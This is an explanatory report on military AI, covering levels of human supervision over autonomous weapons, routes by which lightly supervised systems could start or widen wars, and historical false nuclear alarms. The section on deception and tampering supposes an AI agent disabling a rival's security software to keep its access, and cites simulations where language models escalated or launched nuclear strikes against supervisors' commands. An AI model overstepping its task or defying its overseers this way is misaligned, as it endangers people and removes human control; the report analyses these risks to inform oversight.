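# Wars started, escalated or ended by AI systems with little human supervision: scenarios, evidence and oversight requirements

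## What AI does in a war and what human supervision means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch for attacks, pick out targets, guide drones and missiles, and advise commanders. The practice is much older than chatbots. The former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, dates its American beginnings to May 1943, when a torpedo nicknamed Fido went into combat. Fido detected the noise of German submarines with underwater microphones and steered itself towards it. Air defence came next, and most of the experience is still in that field. The political scientists Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems. These systems generally have a mode in which they fire without a person approving each shot.

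The worry is that AI systems could start or widen a war if the people using them have little time to check them. A less discussed hope is that AI could help end one. Judging either claim requires knowing what a system does and what the people around it can do when it goes wrong.

Much of this software is simple. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the programs in shipboard defensive guns as essentially deterministic, "good old-fashioned AI". Engineers often distinguish automatic machines, which follow a fixed sequence, from autonomous ones, which choose among several actions based on sensor readings. Bode and Watts argue that both kinds cause similar problems for the operators supervising them, because both make the whole system more complex.

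### Four roles

An AI system in a war can warn, advise, act, or stand ready to retaliate.

A warning system turns sensor readings into an alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet system that used Oko satellites to detect the heat of American missile launches raised an alarm for an attack that did not exist. Such software does not control weapons, but it is dangerous because people may believe a false alarm, especially when they have little time to question it.

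An advising system, or decision-support system, proposes targets, assessments or courses of action to a person who decides. An early example is SAGE, the network that directed the air defence of the United States from the late 1950s. It combined reports from radars around the edge of the country, plotted the path of each aircraft, and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators then gave the orders. Later, Work recounts, SAGE could send updates to the firing units with no person in between. This moved it some way from advising towards acting.

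An acting system uses force itself. It is an autonomous weapon system if it selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists several systems that have been in service for decades and can do this under defined conditions: the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on warships, the Patriot missile battery on land, and Harpy-class munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears.

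A retaliatory system responds to signs that an attack has already landed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter to pass launch orders to its nuclear missiles if a first strike killed the leadership. According to later public accounts, its planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The version that entered service required a few officers in a deep bunker to send the order.

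How a mistake causes harm depends on the AI system's role. A false alarm or a bad recommendation does no harm until a person believes it, so someone at least has a chance to catch it. If a system launches an unwanted attack, the other side can see it at once. A retaliatory system has to work even when the people who might have stopped it are dead, so any check has to be in place long before the crisis.

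### In, on and out of the loop

People commonly describe human supervision by where a person stands in a decision loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Most writers trace the three standard positions to *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the campaign group Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report itself presented them as a division already in frequent use, and quoted a document in which the US Air Force foresaw people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

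Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued a directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with its own categories. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the two sets of categories to each other.

| Position of the person | Meaning | Nearest Pentagon category of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system cannot use force until a person approves | Semi-autonomous: engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected |
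| On the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it | Human-supervised autonomous: operators can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Out of the loop | The system acts by itself and no person can step in in time | Autonomous: once active, selects and engages targets without further human intervention |

The Pentagon's categories only loosely match the degree of human supervision. Its "autonomous" class includes both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Its "semi-autonomous" class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which may be impossible to call back after launch. Work describes the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small charges over a group of vehicles. Each charge finds and attacks a vehicle on its own, but the Pentagon counts the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. The directive also left out cyber operations,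 so its categories never covered software that attacks computers.

The Phalanx gun can operate with a human either in the loop or on the loop. The US Navy has carried this radar-guided gun on its ships since 1980, and it fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at incoming missiles and aircraft. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a person normally controls the gun directly, which keeps a human in the loop. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode and the gun engages them by itself. The operator is then on the loop, still watching and able to switch the gun off.

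A supervised weapon moves to the last position if its crew is removed. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, imagines sailors setting Aegis to its most automatic mode, pointing the ship at enemy territory and getting off. His point is that the long service of supervised defences is poor evidence about weapons that search for targets without supervision.

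Switching modes can also bring in quite different software. In CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank's study of the Patriot, the author recalls asking an engineer where the rules for the automatic mode had come from. The contractor had adapted them from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s. The automatic mode was a large change from the semi-automatic mode, in which the Patriot remained very much under the operator's control.

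### Why the labels mislead

Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against rockets, sends an operator a recommended response a split second after it detects a threat. The operator has to decide almost at once, or the interceptor will be too late. This person is formally in the loop, as is the operator of C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx that the US Army used in Iraq. An Army publication described the C-RAM operator as certifying each target. But the writer Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said the operator really has only a veto, which must be used within half a second, and that few people are willing to overrule what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking.

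Bode and Watts offer a finer scale, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack.
2. A person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

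They found that human approval tends to become only a veto once an air-defence system runs at machine speed. They also describe a person who approves a machine's choice as "on the loop", whereas the usual definition puts that person "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire without approval. Two careful writers can therefore label the same system differently. Human Rights Watch had recognised part of the problem in 2012, when it counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor had too little real influence.

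Official assurances can have the same problem. In 2014 a British minister told the House of Lords that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". When Phalanx is in automatic mode, that authorisation can hardly mean more than that a person turned the mode on.

The labels can also understate human control. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine that sat on the deep ocean floor and released a torpedo at enemy submarines with nobody watching. By the usual definition, the human was out of the loop. But the mine did not attack surface ships, no civilian vessels travel at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. The people who chose where to lay the mine and what type of target it would attack arguably had more control over what it hit than a C-RAM operator has in half a second.

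Such control weakens as the limits loosen. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could travel 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but according to Work, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared that the risk of hitting the wrong thing would grow with the area and length of the search. A radio link would have let a person check each target, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

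Work and Horowitz conclude that human judgement belongs mainly at the decision to use a weapon. Work notes that supervising every charge from a single CBU-105 would take 40 operators, each with seconds to act. Horowitz would drop the language of "loops" entirely because it suggests constant oversight, which ordinary guided missiles have never had. Confusion about the required level of supervision extends to senior officers. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who wrongly believed in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement.

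Bode and Watts accept that limits on a weapon's design and on where and when it is used help, but hold that neither should outweigh the person's decision at the moment of use. It matters a great deal whether the facts that justified an attack at launch still hold when the weapon strikes. They usually will for a missile in flight for two minutes, but may not for a weapon that searches for hours over a city or along a tense border. Its target library contains shapes and signatures, not information about events such as a ceasefire that began an hour earlier.

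### Meaningful human control

The phrase that campaigners now use for adequate supervision came out of an argument about British doctrine. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on the strength of its own sensors. This could be entirely legal, the ministry thought, if the system properly assessed the legal principles. The British group Article 36 answered in April 2013, in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), that a person must have meaningful human control over each individual attack. It named three minimum requirements:

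- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system proposed a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- A person must start the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

In its view, setting a few parameters for the mission was clearly not enough. One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to further attacks that each needed timely human thought. Article 36 (2015) later added that control had to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

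The term "meaningful human control" came into wide use without an agreed legal definition. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether the control applied to a weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes testing for it by time, geography and discernment. The US government has consistently opposed the term because, as Horowitz explains, it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet. States at the UN have worked instead with "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which also has no agreed legal definition.

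The Article 36 requirements, the Pentagon's directive and Bode and Watts's study of 28 air-defence systems together suggest five conditions that a supervisor needs in practice.

- Information: the supervisor has to know what is in the target area, why the system has proposed this target and what else is going on around it.
- Time: there must be enough of it to use the information. Germany's Mantis, which protects bases against rockets and shells, can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting something about three kilometres away. Nobody deliberates in that interval.
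- Competence: the supervisor must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, and be able to question its output. Bode and Watts regard strict training as necessary but warn that it is no cure-all.
- Authority: a supervisor who must answer for the attack has to be free to refuse it. A lieutenant who needs a general's leave to overrule the software does not really supervise it.
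- A working way to stop the system: the 2012 directive asked for clear procedures to switch functions on and off. Human Rights Watch could not establish from its sources whether the operator who "monitored" Mantis could also override it.

These conditions depend on one another. A stop button is of little use to an operator who has no time to press it, and more information takes longer to read. The operator of a Phalanx in automatic mode may have the training, the authority and the switch to stop it, but still be unable to judge individual targets. Many governments accept this limit on supervision for a gun that shoots at missiles already closing on the ship, but it is much harder to defend for a system that chooses whom to attack first.

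### Escalation, and what it would mean for AI to start a war

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side considers significant. A state can therefore escalate a conflict without knowing it.

Accidental escalation comes from an act that no one in authority ordered, such as a defensive gun in automatic mode shooting down a neighbour's patrol aircraft in peacetime. Escalation is inadvertent when a deliberate act unintentionally crosses an opponent's threshold. This could happen if a government sent a large group of armed drones close to a rival's coast to show resolve, and the rival mistook them for the first wave of an invasion.

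A human in the loop protects better against accidents than against misjudgements. The five conditions above mostly concern the target, so an officer could meet all of them and approve a lawful strike on the right object without knowing how the opposing government will interpret it. Supervision to prevent inadvertent escalation therefore also needs someone who knows the political situation and has the authority to hold back the strike.

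Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first. It can fail even when every machine works as designed, if leaders come to believe that they will lose their forces by waiting.

It makes sense to say that AI "started" a war if a system's alarm, advice or action set off fighting that no government would otherwise have begun at that time, and if nobody independently and adequately checked the system's output before it took effect. A war that leaders had already chosen does not count, even if software picked all of its targets, and neither does a single mistaken shot that both sides let pass. People would nearly always be part of the cause, because an incident becomes a war only when governments keep responding to it.

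No war is publicly known to have been started, escalated or ended by AI systems with little human supervision. This is only partly reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to trace a decision to bad advice from an AI system. A leader would have signed the decision, and records of the software's role would be classified. A weapon that fired without orders would be much easier to trace because it would leave wreckage and witnesses.

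## How lightly supervised AI could start or widen a war: the theoretical arguments

No lightly supervised AI system is known to have started or widened a war, so the concern rests first on reasoning about how one could. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, admits that this reasoning settles little, because AI is only starting to enter nuclear forces and it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect. The arguments for danger describe six main routes to starting or widening a war, which differ in where the first mistake happens and which human check would have caught it.

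### A false warning

If software misclassifies a harmless sensor reading as a missile attack and an officer passes the alarm upwards, leaders must choose between firing before the missiles are due to land and waiting to find out whether they exist. All of this has to happen within the missiles' flight time, which Altmann and Sauer put at 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017).

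Machine-learning programs pick up patterns from examples. Horowitz points out that there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to train them on, so engineers would have to use simulated ones. A program trained this way may fail on something the simulation left out.

Even a very good detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Take some invented numbers. The chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

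(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

Over a million days there would be about ten attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of alarms would be real. Perfect detection would hardly change that share, but cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 50%.

The political situation matters just as much. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm has about a 91% chance of being real. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because the other side is moving its forces. A program that processes only sensor data cannot adjust for the political situation, so someone has to.

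If a second, equally good sensor also reported an attack, the probability that the attack was real would rise from the original 9% to about 99.9%, provided the two sensors' errors were independent. Two programs trained on the same simulated attacks could easily make the same errors.

The missing check here is a person who has other evidence and is free to call the alarm a malfunction, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Horowitz describes two ways a military that trusts its software could lose this check. It may cut the watch officers, or it may keep them but automation bias may lead them to stop doubting the software.

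### An attack that nobody ordered

Scharre, in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), compares several weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew firing it already knows or suspects is there. Harpy circles for over two and a half hours and finds a target radar by itself. A drone could carry several missiles and stay up for 8 to 24 hours, with or without a person approving each shot.

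If the seeker mistakes a civilian radar for an enemy one, a HARM can hit only what lies within its narrow view during those few minutes, and the crew can stop launching more, whereas a drone that needs no approval to fire can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

The drone is also more likely to be somewhere an attack could start a war. It can return to base, so it can patrol before any fighting has begun, whereas launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack. Operators who send the drone on such a patrol hand over the choice of target and possibly the decision to start hostilities. Scharre thinks governments might well do this in a tense period, because they would have no pilot to lose and the drone could react quickly or defend itself if an enemy jammed its radio link.

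It would then take only a few steps to start a war. A rival switches on a radar near a disputed coast, the signal matches the drone's target library, and the drone fires. The drone has worked as designed, because it hit the kind of object it was built to hit, but its own government did not want a fight at that time. If that government apologizes, the rival has to decide whether to believe that the strike was unintended.

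An apology would be even less convincing if the same fault appeared in many places. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, but a fleet that runs one program can. The result would look like an offensive to the government under fire.

Testing reduces this risk but does not remove it. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which concerns systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways, with little slack between steps. Over long enough use, some serious failures are inevitable in such systems, and designers cannot reliably predict how often they will occur.

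A person who had to approve the individual shot and knew that no war was under way would have prevented the attack. Failing that, someone needs a way to call the weapon back. If both checks fail, the government that suffers a single attack can still pause, ask questions and decide to do nothing.

### Flash war

That pause could disappear if both sides' forces were automated. Scharre calls fighting that spirals before people can stop it a "flash war", and Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) sets out the idea. Altmann and Sauer describe how one might begin. During a severe crisis, two states deploy swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that waits to be hit may be destroyed, so its control software has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, and the swarm fires. The other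 fires back, and both are then responding to real attacks.

Nobody could rehearse this properly. Each side keeps its software secret, so neither can test how the two programs behave together.

The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10% in minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US market regulators. At 2:32 pm, a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It left the selling to a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so the program would sell faster as trading increased.

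High-speed trading firms and others bought the contracts at first. But within 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 of them, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied and began to recover, although some individual shares kept falling for a while. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

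The cause is still in dispute. Scharre, writing for CNAS, notes that US prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with manipulating the market, and that independent research suggests several causes. The episode is good evidence that interacting programs can make a fall worse at a speed people cannot match, but weaker evidence that they can start one on their own.

It also ended in a way that a war could not. An exchange can make all its traders stop, but in war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". The halt that worked was also automatic, so nobody at the exchange had to work out what was happening first.

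To see how much the pace matters, suppose, again with invented numbers, that two systems each respond with 1.2 times the force they have just received. One exchange, meaning a response from each side, multiplies the force by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Ten exchanges multiply it by 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

| Time per exchange | Time to reach 38 times the force | Growth after the first ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
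| One minute | 10 minutes | 38-fold |
| One hour | 10 hours | First exchange still under way |

A duty officer could easily take ten minutes to find out what had happened and reach someone with authority. The damage is done by then in the fast case, but in the slow case the two governments can talk after the first hour, when the force has grown by less than half.

Whether the fighting grows depends on how strongly both sides respond. If one side answers each attack with 1.2 times the force and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of responses shrinks the fighting by 4%. One restrained side can therefore reverse the escalation, but only by accepting more damage than it returns, and a commander would have to write that rule in advance.

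The calculation leaves out limits such as ammunition supply and the time missiles and aircraft take to arrive, however quickly software chooses their targets. One-minute exchanges are plausible for swarms already close together, or for jamming and cyber operations, but not for armies several hundred kilometres apart. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the mechanism does not work if only one side has such weapons.

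Supervisors on both sides would lack time to intervene, and neither would have authority over the other's machines. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns that keeping people in the loop may only delay escalation unless there is a way to stop it on all sides. Human intervention could even make the situation worse, because an unexpected move adds to the confusion.

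### Advice that pushes leaders upward

A war could also escalate quickly even if humans controlled every weapon. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, imagined American and Chinese leaders authorising a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific on 17 May 2024. In their story, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and even the leaders who made the decision were not sure what had caused the war.

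A crisis could escalate if both governments relied on decision-support systems. One government's software summarises the rival's latest move and ranks the possible responses. Its leader has little time and chooses the top-ranked option. The other government's software classifies that response as a sign of hostile intent and recommends a stronger one. Each decision looks reasonable given the information on the screen.

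Time pressure makes people easier to influence. Horowitz uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of thinking to argue that faster warfare pushes leaders away from slow, deliberate thought and towards quick, intuitive judgement. Language models may also have biases of their own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulated crises in which models escalated suddenly and unpredictably.

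A leader can approve or refuse only the options the software presents. Because a person approves everything, the options it left out are easy to overlook. The leader needs an adviser who does not depend on the same software and who will ask how the rival is likely to interpret the move.

Theory gives only limited support to the argument that AI advice makes war more likely, because human advisers have long urged leaders into wars too. To establish that AI adds to the danger, one would have to show that its advice is more aggressive than human advice, or that leaders question it less.

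### Delegated retaliation and the pressure to strike first

A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early, or to arrange for them to be fired without its order. AI could increase that fear. Drones could follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles, as Horowitz explains, and sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. Software could combine the data from both almost in real time.

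The exposed government might then plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads arrive. It might also authorize local commanders in advance to fire (pre-delegation) or build a system that retaliates automatically. Its rival notices and starts to fear being hit first. Neither wants a war, but each would rather strike first if war is coming anyway, so crisis stability is lost. Fast conventional fighting adds to the pressure, because a government may fear losing before it has time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

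Altmann and Sauer see a similar incentive in swarms. Small drones can be cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are hard to stop when they attack from many directions at once. They could damage the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces depend on. An attacker might have little hope of disarming a nuclear power this way, but the possibility would still make both sides more nervous.

The claim about tracking is open to doubt, because an attacker would have to follow every launcher across a large country at the same time, send the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Horowitz doubts that this will be practical soon. Underwater drones also have limited power and poor communications. But governments can still fear a tracking system that does not work, and act on that fear.

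When a state adopts the posture, perhaps years before the crisis, it gives up the check provided by a leader who can safely wait for proof.

### Deception, tampering and systems that overstep

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Scharre's study for CNAS separates three methods:

- Spoofing feeds false data to a system.
- Hacking changes the system itself.
- Behavioural hacking needs no access. An opponent learns how the software reacts and provokes the reaction it wants, as the London trader allegedly did to other firms' trading programs.

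An autonomous weapon that receives a radio order to attack friendly forces will follow it unless someone has built in a test for that case, whereas a soldier would probably dismiss the order as a clumsy trick.

A third party outside the crisis, possibly a small state or a terrorist group, could set two nuclear powers against each other. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, revives this Cold War idea of "catalytic" war in *AI and the Bomb* (2023). Forged videos and false data make this kind of provocation easier to attempt, and AI systems give the forger more places to plant them.

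A system may also overstep its task without outside interference. For example, a military might tell an AI agent to monitor a rival's air-defence network, and the agent might disable some security software to keep its access. If the same network carries the rival's nuclear warnings, the rival may reasonably conclude when it discovers the intrusion that an attack is close, although the agent's commanders wanted only information.

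This kind of failure is hard to find beforehand. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. They contrast AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will behave harmfully.

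An ordinary supervisor may be no help here, because the supervisor's screen shows what the deceived or altered system reports. Someone has to check the inputs independently, and there has to be a way to stop the system without relying on its own software.

### War as a failed bargain

In all six routes, governments eventually choose to keep fighting. This is puzzling because war is expensive, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what stops leaders from finding it.

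Suppose states A and B dispute something with a total value of 1, such as a territory that they could divide. A would win a war with probability *p*. War would cost A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If neither side likes risk for its own sake, both prefer a settlement that gives A a share *x* whenever

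*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so some acceptable settlement exists as long as war costs anything. With invented values of *p* = 0.6, *c*<sub>A</sub> = 0.1 and *c*<sub>B</sub> = 0.15, both sides do better with any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 than by fighting.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two reasons why states may fight anyway. They have private information about their strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to credibly promise to keep a bargain. Powell (2006) connects this second problem with first-strike advantages and large, rapid shifts in power.

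AI could make a settlement harder to reach in several ways. One is by lowering the cost of war, which narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept. If drones replace soldiers and A's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.02, A will no longer accept less than 0.58. A lower cost cannot eliminate the range by itself, but it leaves less room for misjudgement.

Misjudgement is likely, because neither side can easily inspect the other's software, and demonstrating a secret capability may help the opponent counter it. If A puts its chance of winning at *p*<sub>1</sub> and B puts A's chance at *p*<sub>2</sub>, no settlement looks acceptable to both once *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In the original example, this happens if A puts its chance at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5.

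A first-strike advantage can remove the range of settlements both sides would accept, even if they agree on the odds. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A demands at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, but B will concede at most 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. No settlement satisfies both, although war would still hurt both. Swarms that favour the attacker would make this more likely. So would a belief that a rival is about to gain a large lead in military AI, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

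In the same model, AI could also help prevent war. Better intelligence could bring the two sides' estimates of *p* closer together. Reliable monitoring could make promises easier to believe, since each side would soon learn of a breach. And if AI makes war more destructive for both sides, the range of settlements they both prefer to fighting widens, though a war that still broke out would do more damage.

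The model assumes that leaders know they have a choice, but a false warning can convince them that missiles are already on their way and that a settlement is no longer possible.

### The case that AI steadies crises

Much of the argument for danger assumes that governments will behave foolishly. Horowitz asks why a military would fully automate its early warning. Leaders avoid limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. Armed forces want weapons that work and full control of the most destructive ones. Doubts about whether anyone can properly test AI have already slowed its adoption in the American military.

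This is a strong reply to the fear that a government will hand its nuclear weapons to a computer. It is much less persuasive for drones, jamming and cyber operations, where delay can mean losing the fight. Altmann and Sauer recall that Robert Work said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move faster than human reactions. Work then conceded that the country might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines".

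Leaders also sometimes want to give up some control over whether a war starts. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader can instead make what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", creating a real risk that war will start without any such decision, which the opponent can reduce by backing down. Armed autonomous drones along a disputed border would suit this purpose because nobody fully controls them. But the opponent can do the same, and neither side knows how large the combined risk has become.

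Some rulers may also have domestic reasons to delegate to machines. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz suggests that machines run by a few loyalists from a central post could appeal to such rulers.

Another argument for stability is that machines feel no fear or anger and have no instinct to save themselves, so a drone could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. No crew dies when a drone is lost, so a government can also more easily let the incident pass.

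The flash crash did not require panic. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-speed firms traded in the same pattern when prices fell as they had over the previous three days. Their programs carried on as usual in a market where that was no longer enough. Using a machine that cannot panic helps only if its rules suit the situation, and the people who write the rules for a swarm will be under pressure to make it fire first.

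Better sensors offer a more solid benefit. Horowitz argues that faster detection could restore some of the minutes leaders have lost to faster missiles, giving them a chance to think slowly. The warning example above partly supports this, because the big improvement came from fewer false alarms and independent confirmation, both of which good AI might supply. But leaders would have to use the extra minutes for checking. NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar with Horowitz, says that speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory, and a government that fears a quick defeat may not wait.

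AI could also make a country's ability to retaliate more secure. A country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer with uncrewed aircraft or submarines that can stay out for months, since an enemy would find it harder to destroy them all at their bases. It would then have less reason to fire early, but it would also have weaker control over its nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects most countries to find that unacceptable. He names Russia as the exception because it has said it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

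In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay sees the main benefit of AI well before any crisis. Planners could simulate a confrontation hundreds of times to find out where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it. Nuclear strategy has relied for decades on a few historical crises and a limited number of war games, so more material would be welcome. Keay presents the simulations as a way to explore possibilities rather than predict events, which is sensible, since nobody knows how closely a simulated leader resembles a real one.

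Horowitz thinks the optimists and the pessimists may both be right, at different times. People tend to overrate a new technology at first, which makes this the most dangerous time for armed forces to deploy it. After some failures they may trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. A military that distrusts AI might ignore a system that had correctly identified a false alarm. As people gain experience with the technology, their trust comes to match its performance.

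The less sure a state is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the more risk it will probably take by automating while the technology is still unreliable. The United States has little reason to hurry, but North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may feel more tempted to automate early.

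## Past false alarms and failures of automated weapons

Older and simpler military machines have already failed in similar ways. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported nuclear attacks that did not exist, and officers caught the error each time. Crews of highly automated air defences shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two allied jets in 2003. People supervised the machines in every case, which raises the question of why only some of them stopped the mistake.

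### A simulated attack, November 1979

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, collected satellite and radar data in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack, including more than 200 missiles fired from submarines. The same picture went automatically to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

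Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, calls this a distortion and says that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the fault. In a March 1980 letter, its commander, General James Hartinger, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

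Simulated attacks are designed to look real, and NORAD's staff did not recognise this one as a simulation at first. But SAC and the Pentagon had their own lines from some of the sensors. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Jimmy Carter, explained that officers at both places noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A conference of senior officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes, or in eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

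### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on nuclear forces, pieced together the night of 3 June for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) from declassified records that disagree on some details. In Washington time, it went roughly like this:

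- 2:25 am: SAC's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200.
- 2:27: SAC's duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines.
- 2:28 to 2:29: NORAD reports that its sensors have detected nothing. SAC's screen clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard.
- 2:31: SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- 2:37: The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines.
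- 2:39: The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference. Soon afterwards the display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already.
- 2:49: The officer raises the call to a level that brings in more senior commanders. As a result, an airborne command post takes off in the Pacific.
- 2:54 to 2:58: NORAD formally rules out an attack, the conference ends, and SAC stands down.

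*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation by two US senators, reports that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different things.

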